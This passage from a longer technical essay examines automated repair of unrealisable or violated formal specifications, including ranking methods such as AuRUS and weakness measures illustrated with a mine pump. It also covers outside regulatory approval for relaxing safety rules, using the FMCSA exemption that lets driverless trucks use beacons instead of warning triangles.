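Their faster algorithm adapts Dijkstra's shortest-path method and keeps only the smallest set of deletions found so far for each point, so it can miss the smallest set overall. Suppose the route it keeps to a halfway point deletes conditions *a* and *b*, and the rest of the route also requires deleting *c* and *d*, four in total. Another route deletes *c* early and needs only *a*, *c* and *d* in total, but the algorithm has already discarded it because it had no fewer deletions at the halfway point.

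Kim and colleagues report that the algorithm found the best revision in most of their tests. It always finds a valid revision if one exists, but in general there is no fixed limit on how far that revision can be from the best. How the algorithm counts changes is probably a bigger problem for an engineer. It treats deleting "avoid area 2" and deleting "visit area 3" as equally large changes, even if area 2 is a stairwell and area 3 is a charging point. It also returns only one revision, so the engineer has nothing to compare it with.

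### Fitting the requirement to the system

In *Automated Repair of Requirements for Cyber-Physical Systems in Simulink Requirements Tables*, Babikian, Di Sandro and colleagues (2026) take an existing system that violates its requirement and change the requirement until the system complies. This differs from repairing an unrealisable requirement, because a better controller might satisfy the original.

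Simulink is a widely used program for modelling and simulating machines. Each requirement in a Simulink table has a precondition and a postcondition, which must hold whenever the precondition does. The repair tool takes a requirement and recorded simulation runs, at least one of which violates the requirement. It counts a new requirement as "correct" if every recorded run satisfies it.

For example, a car's engine must stay at or below 4,650 revolutions per minute while the throttle and brake are within their normal ranges. In one run it reaches about 4,765. One repair raises the limit to 4,800, and another keeps it at 4,650 but suspends it once the throttle has been almost fully open for 2.56 seconds.

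A limit of 46,500 would also fit the run, so Babikian and colleagues rank repairs by their "desirability", which has three parts:

- **Semantic integrity:** the requirement is not trivially true, and it does not compare quantities in different units, such as engine speed and throttle percentage.
- **Syntactic similarity:** few edits separate the new requirement from the old one.
- **Satisfaction extent:** the limit lies close to the recorded behaviour, and the precondition is not false all the time.

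The tool makes random changes to the requirement, combines promising versions and repeats this for ten generations. Babikian and colleagues tested seven variants of it on 12 requirements from six case studies, including a Toyota fuel controller and three Lockheed Martin models. The most productive variant generated 972 candidates. Of these, 557 held in every recorded run, and 267 of those also had full semantic integrity.

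An expert then reviewed the top ten repairs for each case study under two rankings. When the ranking prioritised satisfaction extent, the top repair was useful in five of the six case studies, and in the sixth, the first useful repair ranked seventh. When it prioritised similarity, five to eight of the top ten repairs in each case study were useful.

However, "useful" meant little more than "not trivial", since the expert mainly rejected requirements that confined a variable to a single value. For example, one requirement limited engine speed during the first ten seconds. The repair ranked highest for similarity replaced *Time* with *Brake* in the condition "Time ≤ 10", so the limit applied only when the brake torque was at most 10, on a scale that runs to 325. This accidental swap counted as useful, but it is hard to see why anyone would want the resulting requirement.

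The method also assumes, as Babikian and colleagues acknowledge, that engineers have already decided to change the requirement and not the system. They give the example of a component that engineers replaced on purpose, which left the old requirement out of date. Two of the six models in their tests originally satisfied their requirements, so the researchers used versions with faults that earlier work had deliberately introduced. The software in those versions was therefore what needed fixing. With satisfaction extent ranked first, the expert still judged all of the top ten repairs to the requirement useful for one faulty model and nine of the top ten for the other. This is a fair way to test the search, but the results would not warn engineers who had wrongly decided to change the requirement.

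### Goals and obstacles

*Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* (2000), by Axel van Lamsweerde and Emmanuel Letier, had already described a wider range of responses. In their method, a *goal* is something that the system and the people around it should achieve together. Analysts find broader goals by asking why each goal exists, and narrower ones by asking how to achieve it. They assign each of the narrowest goals to one *agent*, which may be a person, a device or a program.

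An *obstacle* is a condition that can occur and would make a goal fail. If the pump must stay off when methane is present, methane during high water is an obstacle to draining the mine. Analysts search for obstacles before anyone builds the system, then choose a response to each. The table shows how several of these responses apply to the mine.

| Response | In the mine | Do the tools automate it? |
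|---|---|---|
| Weaken the goal | run the pump at high water only in clear air | yes |
| Restore the goal later | stop for methane, then clear the water within an hour of the air clearing | partly, by changing time limits |
| Prevent the obstacle | ventilate the mine | partly, by finding the assumption that must hold |
| Replace the goal | get everyone out before the mine floods | no |
| Reassign responsibility | give drainage to a crew with a separate air-driven pump | no |

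The tools search only among changes to the formulas they receive, so they miss the last two responses. In the pump example, no search could propose evacuating the miners, because the specification has no variable for where they are. The tools also make weakening a requirement the easiest response. An engineer with a deadline may pick the best repair on the list without asking whether any of them is good. The method further relies on engineers being able to read the formulas they approve.

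The tools also don't propose changes to the system itself. The aircraft repair comes closest, because buying faster switches would make its assumption of a 40 ms response time true. But the tool produced only the 40 ms figure, and the engineers have to find out whether such switches exist.

The best repair can depend on why a requirement exists. The methane guarantee exists because a running pump may ignite the gas. If the owners installed a pump with a sealed motor that cannot ignite methane, they could weaken the guarantee so that the pump runs whenever the water is high, and the mine would neither flood nor explode. With the old pump, the same weakened guarantee would put the miners at risk of an explosion.

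## Require approval from outside the developer

Suppose the mine's owners install the sealed motor and let the pump run in methane. The miners have only the owners' word that the motor cannot ignite the gas. The owners profit from keeping the mine open, and the miners die if the owners are wrong. This is the main argument for the view that a safety requirement belongs partly to the people it protects, so whoever owns the requirement needs approval from someone independent, usually a public regulator, before relaxing it.

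Even competent and honest engineers who choose among a tool's repairs work for the company that benefits from a weaker requirement. A regulator can demand evidence that the company would not have gathered for itself, attach conditions to its approval and withdraw that approval later. Unlike a recall, this control can work before anyone is hurt. A dispute in the United States over warning triangles for driverless trucks has tested it since 2023.

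### A rule that no driverless truck can obey

When a commercial truck stops on a US highway for any reason other than ordinary traffic, its driver must switch on the hazard lights and set out warning devices, such as three reflective triangles, within ten minutes. According to Land Line's *FMCSA exemption gives driverless trucks a green light* (2026), two triangles go on the side facing approaching traffic, about 10 and 100 feet (3 and 30 metres) from the truck, and the third goes 100 feet away in the other direction. If a bend or the crest of a hill within 500 feet hides the truck, the driver must place a device 100 to 500 feet away in that direction.

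A driverless truck has nobody to carry the triangles. In logical form, the rule is

G(stopped → F[0,10] placed),

where F[0,10] means "at some moment within the next ten minutes". The environment can win by bursting a tyre, because nothing the truck's software does afterwards can make *placed* true. The pump's specification needed two conflicting guarantees to become unrealisable, but here one is enough. Stopping, the usual fallback for an automated vehicle, is exactly what triggers the rule.

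A company can comply by keeping a person in the truck, which is why Reason's *The Trump Administration Waives Obscure Safety Rule Blocking Driverless Trucks* (2025) called the rule a de facto ban on driverless trucking. Waymo and Aurora, which develop automated vehicles, asked the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) for a five-year exemption that would let their trucks use flashing amber beacons on the cab instead. FMCSA, which regulates commercial trucks, published their request in March 2023 (FMCSA, 2023).

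### How a company argues for an exemption

The legal test, as FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2024) explains, is whether the exemption would probably achieve at least the level of safety that would exist without it. The process has four steps:

1. The company names the rules it wants relief from, explains why and for how long, analyses the effect on safety, and describes what it will do to keep people equally safe.
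2. FMCSA publishes the request and invites public comments.
3. FMCSA decides whether the request passes the test.
4. It publishes its decision. If it agrees, it names who is exempt, from which rules, for how long and on what conditions. If it refuses, it gives reasons, and the company may apply again once it can answer them.

An exemption lasts up to five years, and FMCSA can renew it. A different agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, handles exemptions from the federal standards for how vehicles are built.

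The mine's owners could argue for their sealed motor in the same way. They would explain how the motor serves the purpose of the methane guarantee, submit results from testing it in methane, agree to regular inspections of its seals, report every fault, and apply again when the permission expired.

A sound revision therefore depends on identifying the rule's purpose correctly. Land Line's *OOIDA pokes holes in driverless truck exemption request* (2026) quotes a comment by Michael Eaton, who argued that the core function of triangles is "advance warning distance" and that visibility alone is not enough. A beacon sits on the cab, at the front of the truck. If the truck is 70 feet long, the farthest triangle is 170 feet (52 metres) closer to approaching drivers than the beacon. A driver at 65 miles per hour covers that distance in 1.8 seconds. Near a bend, where the triangle may be 500 feet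 behind the truck, the difference grows to six seconds.

This may not matter on a straight road, because drivers might see a bright beacon from much farther away than a reflective triangle. But around a bend, they may not see the beacon until they can also see the truck.

### Why the regulator refused

The companies submitted two studies. Waymo sponsored one on a closed track in Virginia, where 48 drivers encountered a stopped truck by day or at night. Aurora conducted the other by parking a truck beside an interstate in Texas and recording how more than 7,000 passing vehicles responded. Both companies concluded that beacons worked at least as well as triangles.

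FMCSA rejected the application in December 2024. Its most damaging criticism was that neither study had measured how drivers react to a stopped truck with no warning device. Drivers may have slowed down or moved over because they saw the truck, in which case the two devices would have appeared equivalent even if neither had any effect.

In Aurora's study, the overall percentage of drivers who responded was 2.75 per cent higher with beacons than with triangles. But triangles did slightly better in five of the eight combinations of road shape and daylight or darkness. Aurora tested beacons for only eight minutes in each combination, or about an hour altogether.

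On Waymo's track, all 12 drivers who met triangles after a bend in daylight noticed the truck, compared with nine of the 12 who met beacons. FMCSA called the beacons' result significantly worse. That is too strong, because if the devices were equally noticeable, chance would put all three drivers who missed the truck in the beacon group about one time in nine. But the law requires the applicant to show equivalence, so a study too small to settle the question counts against the applicant.

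FMCSA also noted that people, not automated driving systems, switched on the beacons in both studies. The request did not specify the beacons' exact position, and it covered "any configuration of similar effectiveness". It would have applied to the whole industry, including companies that did not yet operate trucks. The agency suggested that a narrower request might succeed if it defined the beacons more precisely, named the companies and limited the exemption to particular locations.

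### Three-month waivers

Aurora sued, and Land Line's *Aurora says DOT has approved its warning device exemption* (2025) quotes the company's complaint that the refusal held back the industry "for no valid or lawful reason". In October 2025, FMCSA gave Aurora a three-month waiver, and the company announced that it would withdraw the lawsuit. FMCSA kept renewing the waiver, and the last version, *Waiver of Warning Device Requirements* (2026), ran from July to 9 October.

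The conditions in FMCSA's *Waiver of Warning Device Requirements* (2025) answer several of the earlier objections. The beacons had to be amber, meet a published brightness standard and have a backup power source. They had to start flashing within ten minutes of a stop and continue until the truck moved again or someone recovered it. Trucks had to operate mainly on interstate highways, and could use other roads only when necessary and within their validated operational design domain. They could not carry passengers or hazardous materials.

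A company had to report any crash within five days if the beacons were on or should have been. At the end of the term, it had to report how far its trucks had travelled, how often and why the beacons had come on, and any malfunctions. It also had to tell FMCSA within five days if it learned that the beacons were probably no longer as safe as the original devices.

Other objections remained.

| Objection in December 2024 | What FMCSA and Aurora did next |
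|---|---|
| The beacon's design is too vague | FMCSA specified its colour, brightness, position and power supply |
| There is too little monitoring | FMCSA required crash reports and a report on each term |
| People switched on the beacons in the tests | Aurora used the beacons on trucks in service |
| There is too little evidence about bends and hills | Aurora submitted the same two studies again in 2026 |
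| The request covers the whole industry | FMCSA let other companies join by certifying that they met the conditions |

The waiver allowed beacons 100 inches (2.5 metres) above the ground, although Waymo's supporting tests had placed them at 110 inches (2.8 metres). Another company could start using the waiver one business day after notifying FMCSA, or sooner if the agency acknowledged the notice. FMCSA had said in its refusal that it grants industry-wide exemptions only on a very limited basis.

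### Ten hours of evidence

Aurora applied for a five-year exemption in 2026. FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2026) gives Aurora's results from the first three-month waiver. Aurora had operated 34 trucks over more than 500,000 miles, and to its knowledge the beacons had worked without a fault. None of these trucks had been in a collision while stopped on the road with the beacons on.

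A beacon does nothing while the truck is moving, so the relevant figure is flashing time rather than mileage. The beacons flashed for nearly ten hours across the whole fleet. Even if trucks with beacons were hit once in every 3.3 hours of stopping, an implausibly high rate, there would be about a 5 per cent chance of no crash in ten hours. Aurora's record is therefore reasonable evidence that the lamps switch on and stay on, but almost no evidence of whether they prevent crashes as well as triangles do.

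Better evidence from normal operations would take a long time to collect. Suppose, for illustration, that a stopped truck with triangles is hit once every 10,000 hours. A company would need about 30,000 hours of stops with beacons and no crashes to show with 95 per cent confidence that beacons are no worse. Aurora expects to have thousands of trucks within five years. If 2,000 trucks stopped as often as the first 34 did, they would need about 13 years to reach that total. A controlled experiment that included a truck with no device would be much quicker.

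### The exemption of October 2026

FMCSA granted the exemption from 7 October 2026 to 7 October 2031. *FMCSA clears way for driverless trucks to replace warning triangles* (Garner-Bunch, 2026) reports that the beacons must now come on within five minutes, and that companies must submit reports annually and within five days of a crash. Other companies with qualifying trucks may use the exemption after notifying FMCSA. *U.S. Approves Beacons Instead of Triangles for Certain Level 4 Autonomous Trucks* (Cruz, 2026) reports that the ban on passengers and hazardous cargo remains.

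FMCSA acknowledged that a beacon might fail if the truck were lying on its side. According to Land Line, the agency answered that triangles can fall over too, and that it "has no data suggesting" beacons fail more often. The agency had refused the companies in 2024 because they lacked data on unusual conditions, but now it treated a lack of data as a reason to approve. The approval's new conditions reduce some risks, but they do not justify moving the burden of proof from the company to its critics.

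Cruz reports that the agency also counted a benefit to drivers, who would no longer have to walk into traffic to put out triangles. In 2024 it had set this benefit aside because the request mainly concerned trucks with no driver to protect. Whether the benefit should count depends on what would happen without the exemption. If a person would otherwise drive the same load, the exemption spares that driver the risk. If the load would otherwise not travel by truck, the exemption protects no driver and adds a risk that other motorists will hit the stopped truck.

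### Who speaks for the people at risk

The people the rule protects disagreed. The Fraternal Order of Police (2026), whose members work beside stopped vehicles, supported the beacons because it thought they would make trucks easier to see. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA), which represents small-business truckers, replied that the studies did not cover enough kinds of road and weather. Its members share the road with driverless trucks but also compete with them for work, so the association is not a neutral representative of road users either.

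Anyone could comment on the request, and FMCSA received more than 400 comments. But by then Aurora had been using the beacons under waivers for six months. The first waiver had also barred states from enforcing conflicting laws against these trucks in interstate commerce, so motorists worried about the change could not rely on state regulators to require the triangles again.

Kostas Giannoulias, who hauls freight in a cargo van in areas of Texas and Oklahoma where Aurora operates, challenged the waivers in court in September 2026. Land Line reports that FMCSA disputed his right to sue, arguing that his chance of meeting a disabled truck and being harmed by its beacons was too speculative. On 5 October, the court declined to suspend the waiver while it considered the case. The same day, Giannoulias asked it to reconsider, citing internal material that he said came from an Aurora employee.

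FMCSA's argument shows a weakness in relying on courts to protect road users. A small risk spread over millions of motorists can add up to many injuries, but each motorist's risk may be too small for a court to consider. This makes it more important for the regulator to test the company's evidence properly.

### Delay and regulatory capture

Developers object that outside approval takes too long. Aurora waited about two and a half years from the publication of its first request to its first waiver, and another year for the exemption. If driverless trucks cause fewer crashes than human drivers, the delay may have led to more crash deaths while protecting people from a rare danger on the shoulder.

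The best answer to this is a small trial under a short-term permission. The first waiver exposed road users to only 34 of Aurora's trucks, and FMCSA could have ended it if problems had appeared. A short trial can also test specific points, such as whether the beacons switch on reliably. The mistake in this case was to treat the trial as evidence on a question it could not test. FMCSA could have required an experiment with an unmarked truck as a condition of the waiver, and Aurora would have had the results when it applied for a five-year permission.

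Critics object from the other side that a regulator may come to serve the industry it regulates, which economists call *regulatory capture*. OOIDA called the exemption a "corporate carve-out". FMCSA first refused, then issued a waiver while Aurora was suing it, and finally approved an exemption supported by the same two studies. It also told the court that the waiver would promote innovation, which is not part of the test of equivalent safety. This gives the critics good grounds for suspicion, but it does not prove capture. The presidency had changed between the refusal and the waiver, and the conditions had become stricter.

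Letting the developer decide alone would not solve the problem of regulatory capture, since the company would then control the decision directly. When a regulator has to publish its reasons, the public can also see when it changes its mind. Because FMCSA had to publish its refusal, anyone can compare the standard it applied in 2024 with the one it applied two years later. This protection is incomplete because, under the first waiver, a company could mark the data in its reports as confidential business information, and FMCSA would withhold it from the public as far as the law allowed.

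OOIDA fears that Congress will weaken outside checks further. In Land Line's *OOIDA on driverless truck exemption*, OOIDA criticises the SELF DRIVE Act, a bill that would create national rules for automated vehicles. OOIDA reads the bill as requiring a company to write a *safety case*, an argument for why its vehicle is safe, without requiring the government to verify it.

### Permission to break a traffic rule

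A company can describe a beacon to a regulator years before a truck needs it. Exceptions to traffic rules are harder to approve, because the reason to break a rule may arise within seconds on a particular street. A regulator can't approve each breach as it happens, so it has to decide in advance which kinds to allow.

The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on legal reform, raised this problem in a 2018 consultation paper on automated vehicles. They asked whether a vehicle should be able to mount the pavement to avoid a collision, to let an emergency vehicle pass, or to keep traffic flowing. They also asked whether it should ever exceed the speed limit by a margin the police tolerate.

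The Highway Code, Britain's official guide to road rules, bans driving on pavements except in an emergency, so a swerve onto the pavement to avoid a collision may need no new permission. Mounting the pavement to keep traffic flowing is much harder to defend, because it would put pedestrians at risk for the benefit of people in vehicles.

Police officers can use their discretion to overlook a driver who briefly reaches 33 miles per hour in a 30 zone, but still prosecute someone who does it outside a school. If a developer programs every car to use the whole margin, it in effect raises the speed limit without Parliament's approval.

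Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which followed the Commissions' review, a vehicle counts as travelling legally if it has an "acceptably low risk" of committing a traffic infraction. The Act also requires ministers to publish a statement of safety principles, which must aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Ministers must consult organisations that represent road users and road safety, as well as businesses, before they finalise the statement. The consultation on the draft opened on 17 June 2026.

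A standard based on a careful and competent driver helps with the pavement example, since we can ask what such a driver would do when an ambulance approaches. But it does not give software a precise rule, because careful drivers may disagree about how close a pedestrian has to be for the car to stay on the road. A developer still has to choose a distance, and someone outside the company has to decide whether it is acceptable.

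Countries still have decisions to make after a vehicle receives international approval. On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted a regulation on automated driving. Countries that apply a UN vehicle regulation generally accept one another's approvals under it, so a manufacturer does not need a separate technical approval in each. But each country sets its own traffic law, and an earlier UN regulation, on automated lane keeping, requires the system to follow the traffic rules of the country where it is driving. If two countries disagree about when a car may cross a solid line, the same approved car has to behave differently in each.

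### Legal permissions as formal repairs

Most of these decisions correspond to a change that an engineer could make to a specification.

| Decision in practice | Formal operation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow the operational design domain | Strengthen an assumption | The truck stays within its validated operating area |
| Grant a waiver or exemption | Remove a guarantee | The truck no longer has to set out triangles |
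| Find an alternative equally safe | Substitute another guarantee | The truck switches on its beacons within five minutes |
| Allow an exception to a traffic rule | Weaken a guarantee | A car may mount the pavement in an emergency |
| Accept a low risk of infractions | Replace "always" with a limit on probability | A car may occasionally break a traffic rule |

FMCSA's exemption combines the first three operations. Its replacement guarantee is

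G(stopped → F[0,5] beacons),

which is neither weaker nor stronger than the original. A truck with beacons and no triangles satisfies only the new guarantee, and one with triangles and no beacons satisfies only the old one. Logic alone therefore cannot establish that the substitute is equally safe, which is why the studies mattered so much.

The match is also incomplete because a waiver includes reasons as well as a formula, and the permission can end if those reasons turn out to be wrong. Suppose crash reports showed that drivers often fail to see the beacons in fog. A truck could still satisfy the new formula, but the first waiver's terms would require FMCSA to withdraw permission from any company whose trucks had become less safe.

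A waiver also makes particular people accountable. When another company wanted to use Aurora's waiver, someone had to sign a statement, under penalty of perjury, that the company had suitable beacons and would obey the conditions. A repair tool can produce a new guarantee, but it can't be held legally responsible if the guarantee rests on a false claim.

Finally, a waiver has an end date. An engineer could also write one into a formula, so that the old guarantee returned automatically, but nobody would then have to review the evidence. Unless FMCSA renews the trucks' exemption or changes the rule before the exemption expires in October 2031, their operators will again face a rule they cannot obey. Similarly, the owners of the sealed pump would have to show after five years that the motor's seals still kept the gas out, even if the motor had been safe when it was new.

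## Does the smallest logical change do the least harm?

A small change to a formula can do great harm, as the mine pump shows. Many automated repair tools still choose the repair closest to the original specification, on the reasoning that engineers mean most of what they write, so a small change should preserve most of what they wanted. The tools measure this distance because they have no information about injuries, whereas FMCSA had to judge whether beacons would protect motorists as well as triangles do.

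### Counting what each repair permits

The two signals at one step and the pump's setting at the next can combine in eight ways. The original guarantees permit four of these. The pump can be on or off after neither signal, must be on after high water alone, and must be off after methane alone. The table shows how many combinations each repair permits when the assumptions are ignored.

| Change to the guarantees | Combinations permitted | Original four kept | What the pump may do |
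|---|---|---|---|
| Require the pump at high water only if there is no methane | 5 | 4 | stay off while the mine floods |
| Require it off for methane only if the water is not high | 5 | 4 | run in methane at high water |
| Delete the high-water guarantee | 6 | 4 | never run |
| Delete the methane guarantee | 6 | 4 | run in methane at any time |
| Delete "not" from the methane guarantee | 5 | 3 | it must run whenever there is methane |

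The crudest measure of closeness is the number of formulas changed. It gives all five repairs the same score, because each changes one guarantee.

Comparing which behaviours each revision permits distinguishes more finely between revisions. Deleting the high-water guarantee permits everything that the exemption for methane permits, and more, so the exemption is closer to the original. But this comparison cannot rank the two exemptions, because they respond in opposite ways when both signals occur together.

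Counting gives every repair a number, so a tool can compare any two. Both exemptions get the same number because each adds one combination to the original four, but one lets the mine flood and the other risks an explosion.

In the last row, deleting one word makes the specification realisable, because the pump can run after either signal. This repair also permits five combinations, but it forbids switching the pump off after methane alone, which was one of the original four. A useful measure therefore has to include how many of the original combinations a repair keeps, as well as the total it permits.

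### AuRUS

Brizzio, Cordy and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Repair of Unrealisable LTL Specifications Guided by Model Counting*, built such a measure into a repair tool called AuRUS. It is a *genetic algorithm*, which keeps a population of candidates, alters them at random and retains those with the highest scores:

1. AuRUS makes copies of the original specification and adds an assumption to each. The assumption may be that one input is true infinitely often, that all the inputs are never true together, or that they are all true together infinitely often.
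2. It produces new candidates by combining parts of two specifications, or by changing a variable or operator in an assumption or guarantee.
3. It scores each candidate and keeps the best, up to a population of 100.
4. It repeats the last two steps until it has generated 1,000 candidates or two hours have passed.

For the pump, "all the inputs are never true together" is the no-coincidence assumption, so AuRUS has that repair before it begins to search.

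The score is a weighted sum of three parts. The *status* is 1 for a realisable candidate, 0.5 for one that is satisfiable but unrealisable, and lower for one that contradicts itself. The *syntactic similarity* depends on how many parts of formulas the candidate shares with the original. The *semantic similarity* is

½ × [#(S ∧ S′, k) / #(S, k) + #(S ∧ S′, k) / #(S′, k)],

where S is the original, S′ is the candidate, and #(S, k) is the number of behaviours of length *k* that satisfy S. The first fraction is the share of the original behaviours that survive, and the second is the share of the candidate's behaviours that the original also permitted.

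For one step of the pump's guarantees, this formula gives each exemption a score of ½ × (4/4 + 4/5) = 0.9. Deleting either guarantee scores 0.83, and deleting "not" scores 0.675. This order is sensible, but the exemptions still tie, as they do on syntactic similarity, because their formulas have the same shape.

Exact counting is too slow for realistic specifications, so AuRUS approximates it. It converts the formula into an automaton and records the number of transitions between each pair of states in a matrix. Raising the matrix to the power *k* gives the number of paths of length *k*. For example, the formula G(p → X q) allows all four settings of *p* and *q* at each step, except after a step where *p* is true, when it allows only the two with *q* true. AuRUS counts 108 paths of four steps for this formula. The exact method counts 351 models, because it also distinguishes the ways each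 path can loop back and repeat for ever.

The approximation gives poor counts but good rankings. Brizzio and colleagues compared it with the exact method on ten sets of 50 formulas. The rankings were identical in nine sets and differed on two formulas in the tenth. The approximation took about two seconds per set, and the exact method took about 6,000.

### What the repairs were worth

AuRUS repaired all 26 unrealisable specifications in each of ten runs. Five of the specifications came from the research literature, 13 from a synthesis competition and eight from students' robot projects. AuRUS found from three to more than 600 repairs per specification. For the mine pump, it found 481 on average, in about 15 minutes, including some equivalent to repairs people wrote by hand. Random mutation found 31. Across all the specifications, AuRUS found 23 times as many repairs as random mutation, although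 random mutation did better on three specifications.

Most of this success came from checking realisability rather than measuring closeness. The best settings typically gave the realisability status 70 to 90 per cent of the total weight. When Brizzio and colleagues removed it from the score, AuRUS did about as badly as random mutation, or worse.

Brizzio and colleagues also graded the ten highest-ranked repairs by syntactic and semantic similarity, the same measures that had guided the search. The test shows that AuRUS finds close repairs, but it provides no evidence that close repairs are safe. The researchers make no such claim, and they expect a domain expert to review the results. But an expert with 481 repairs for one pump will depend heavily on the ranking.

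The length of the behaviours also affects the ranking. Over the 20 steps that Brizzio and colleagues used, the original guarantees permit 4²⁰ sequences of combinations and each exemption permits 5²⁰, so the second fraction in the formula falls from 0.8 to about 0.01. Each exemption then scores 0.506, barely above the 0.500 for deleting both guarantees, which leaves no requirements at all. Deleting "not" still scores far lower, at 0.002.

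### A measure of long-run freedom

Cavezza, Alrajeh and György (2018), in *A Weakness Measure for GR(1) Formulae*, avoid this problem by measuring how fast the number of permitted behaviours grows with their length. They developed the measure mainly to compare assumptions that inclusion cannot rank. If a formula permits *c* combinations at every step, and the specification has *n* true-or-false variables, the measure is

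log *c* / log 2ⁿ.

The score runs from 0, when only one combination of variable values is possible at each step, to 1, when there are no restrictions. With the pump's three variables, the original guarantees score 0.67, each version with an exemption scores 0.77, and each version with a deletion scores 0.86. These scores stay the same however long the pump runs.

For formulas that constrain every step, this growth rate equals *entropy*, an older measure. Entropy cannot rank liveness conditions because they rule out no finite sequence of steps, so they don't change the count. Cavezza and colleagues therefore use the *Hausdorff dimension*, a measure of size from fractal geometry that depends on what a formula permits in the long run. They add a second number for the size of what the liveness conditions exclude. A lower second number means a weaker formula.

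In the example of the lift with three floors, the assumption that someone presses button 1 infinitely often has an exclusion score of 0.695. The assumption that someone presses button 2 or button 3 infinitely often has a score of 0.5975. Neither assumption implies the other, but the second is weaker by this measure, which seems right because there are more ways to satisfy it.

In a more worrying example, Cavezza and colleagues added an alarm that must bring the lift to a stop. They then compared the assumption that nobody ever presses button 1 with the assumption that the alarm never sounds. The alarm assumption was weaker, with a growth score of 0.3746 against 0.3694. They consider this the right result because the alarm assumption excludes only behaviours that end in a stop, whereas the other prevents the lift from serving floor 1. But a controller built on the alarm assumption may ignore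 the alarm. Choosing the weakest assumption, as is usual, would therefore keep the service to floor 1 but lose the emergency stop.

The measure's designers deliberately left out probabilities, which they regard as arbitrary parameters that may not reflect a formula's true weakness. But those parameters are essential for measuring harm, because a count gives a step with clear air and low water as much weight as a step in which the pump runs in methane.

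### How a count can break the tie

The count so far leaves out the pump's assumptions. Under the falling-water assumption, the water is never high just after the pump has run for two steps. Including this assumption in the count breaks the tie between the exemptions, even though it has nothing to do with gas.

The exemption that runs the pump in methane keeps the pump on more often, so the falling-water assumption applies more often and removes more behaviours. With each extra step, the number of behaviours that satisfy both the assumption and the guarantees grows by a factor of about 4.4 under this exemption, compared with about 4.7 under the exemption that keeps the pump off and about 3.8 under the original. The repair that risks an explosion is now closer to the original, and a tool that chose the smallest addition to the original's behaviours would select it.

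Counts also depend on how engineers describe the mine. If they replace the single methane variable with two sensors, either of which can detect the gas, and again leave out the assumptions, there are 16 combinations. Deleting the high-water guarantee permits 10 of them, and deleting the methane guarantee permits 12. The two deletions tied with one sensor, so adding the second changes the ranking even though the danger is the same.

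In their 2026 paper on adapting specifications, Georgescu and colleagues raise the related objection that nobody has shown that a larger gap between two formulas on the weakness measure corresponds to a larger difference in how weak they are. They conclude that there is still no meaningful number for comparing two formulas, neither of which implies the other.

### Preference rules without numbers

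Georgescu and colleagues therefore rank repairs by inclusion alone. They consider a system that has met behaviour its assumptions exclude, such as high water and methane together. A valid repair must permit what the system observed, must be realisable, and may only weaken the original assumptions and guarantees. Their axioms rank valid repairs as follows:

- If two repairs have equivalent assumptions, the one with stronger guarantees is better.
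- If they have equivalent guarantees, the one with stronger assumptions is better.
- A repair that is stronger in both respects is better.
- If neither set of guarantees implies the other, neither repair is better.

If one repair has stronger guarantees and another has stronger assumptions, an engineer can combine those guarantees with those assumptions. The combination is still realisable, because strengthening an assumption only restricts what the environment can do. When the assumptions of several repairs are incomparable, the engineer can require all of them at once. Every repair can then use the same assumptions, so the engineer only has to compare the guarantees.

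These rules do remove needlessly destructive repairs. Georgescu and colleagues first tried a simple method that deletes the violated assumption and then as few guarantees as possible. For the pump, it produced one controller that ran the pump all the time and another that never ran it. Under the axioms, both exemptions in the table are better than these repairs, because each keeps one guarantee whole and most of the other.

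The rules do not rank two repairs that each sacrifice a different guarantee. Georgescu and colleagues illustrate this by replacing *highwater*, *methane* and *pump* with the letters *a*, *b* and *c*. One repair keeps "after *a*, turn *c* on", the other keeps "after *b*, turn *c* off", and the letters give no reason to prefer either. With the original names restored, they prefer to keep the methane guarantee, because breaking it could cause an explosion. An algorithm without that knowledge should pass both repairs to a stakeholder who has it.

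### Should a repair keep its assumptions strong?

The preference for stronger assumptions reverses the usual advice, which is to choose the weakest sufficient assumption so that the controller works in the widest range of environments. Cavezza and colleagues stated this view in their 2019 work on minimal assumptions. Georgescu and colleagues know of no earlier proposal to prefer the strongest assumption.

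Their reason is that one surprise reveals little about the environment. Many weaker assumptions would allow the observed behaviour, but a very permissive one also allows behaviour that nobody has seen, which they call *overgeneralisation*. If a later surprise forces the engineers to weaken the assumptions again, the assumptions may become too weak to support the guarantees. The engineers would then have to give up a guarantee that a more cautious first repair might have saved.

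They support this with a small constructed example that has two inputs, *a* and *b*. The specification is realisable if *a* or *b* is true at every step, and also if *a* is true infinitely often. But the strongest GR(1) assumption they could find that covers both cases is that *a* or *b* is true infinitely often, and under that assumption no controller exists. (Their listed observation has both inputs false, which the first assumption would not permit, but the example works if *b* is true.)

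This is a good argument against weakening assumptions so far that a guarantee must be dropped. It is less convincing when all the guarantees can be kept either way. Suppose methane appears in a mine whose specification assumed there was none. The engineers could now assume that it always clears within an hour, or only that it always clears eventually. A controller that can drain the mine under the weaker assumption can also drain it under the stronger one. The engineers lose no guarantee by building that controller, and it still protects the miners when the gas lasts for two hours.

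After a later surprise, the engineers can return to the original assumptions and choose a new repair using both observations, rather than building on the last repair. They can also keep the one-hour limit as an alarm while the controller relies only on the weaker assumption.

The preference for strong assumptions also affects who chooses the repair. In all five case studies, Georgescu and colleagues found a repair that their axioms ranked above the simple deletions. For the mine pump, their search narrowed 1,218 distinct realisable repairs to 17 and then to one, which kept both guarantees in full. They welcome this as "bypassing the necessity of stakeholder involvement".

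However, no pump setting can satisfy both guarantees after both signals. If an assumption permits the observed coincidence and still preserves both guarantees, it must exclude the coincidence from the situations in which the controller has to act. Unless something physical in the mine enforces that exclusion, the choice between a flood and an explosion remains, but the stakeholder can no longer make it.

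### Adding severity to the measure

Defenders of automated repair can reasonably reply that if the formulas omit severity, engineers can add it to break the tie. Suppose they assign a penalty of 10 to leaving the pump off at high water and a penalty of 100 to running it in methane. Each exemption still adds one combination, but the tool can now rank them by penalty. A priority order would also break the tie, without numbers. Georgescu and colleagues also mention an earlier method that gives each violation a penalty and limits the system's total penalty to a fixed multiple of the environment's.

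They say that ranking guarantees is difficult in practice because industrial specifications have many of them and the people affected may not know enough about the details. They suggest that software might one day derive priorities from principles that stakeholders state in ordinary language.

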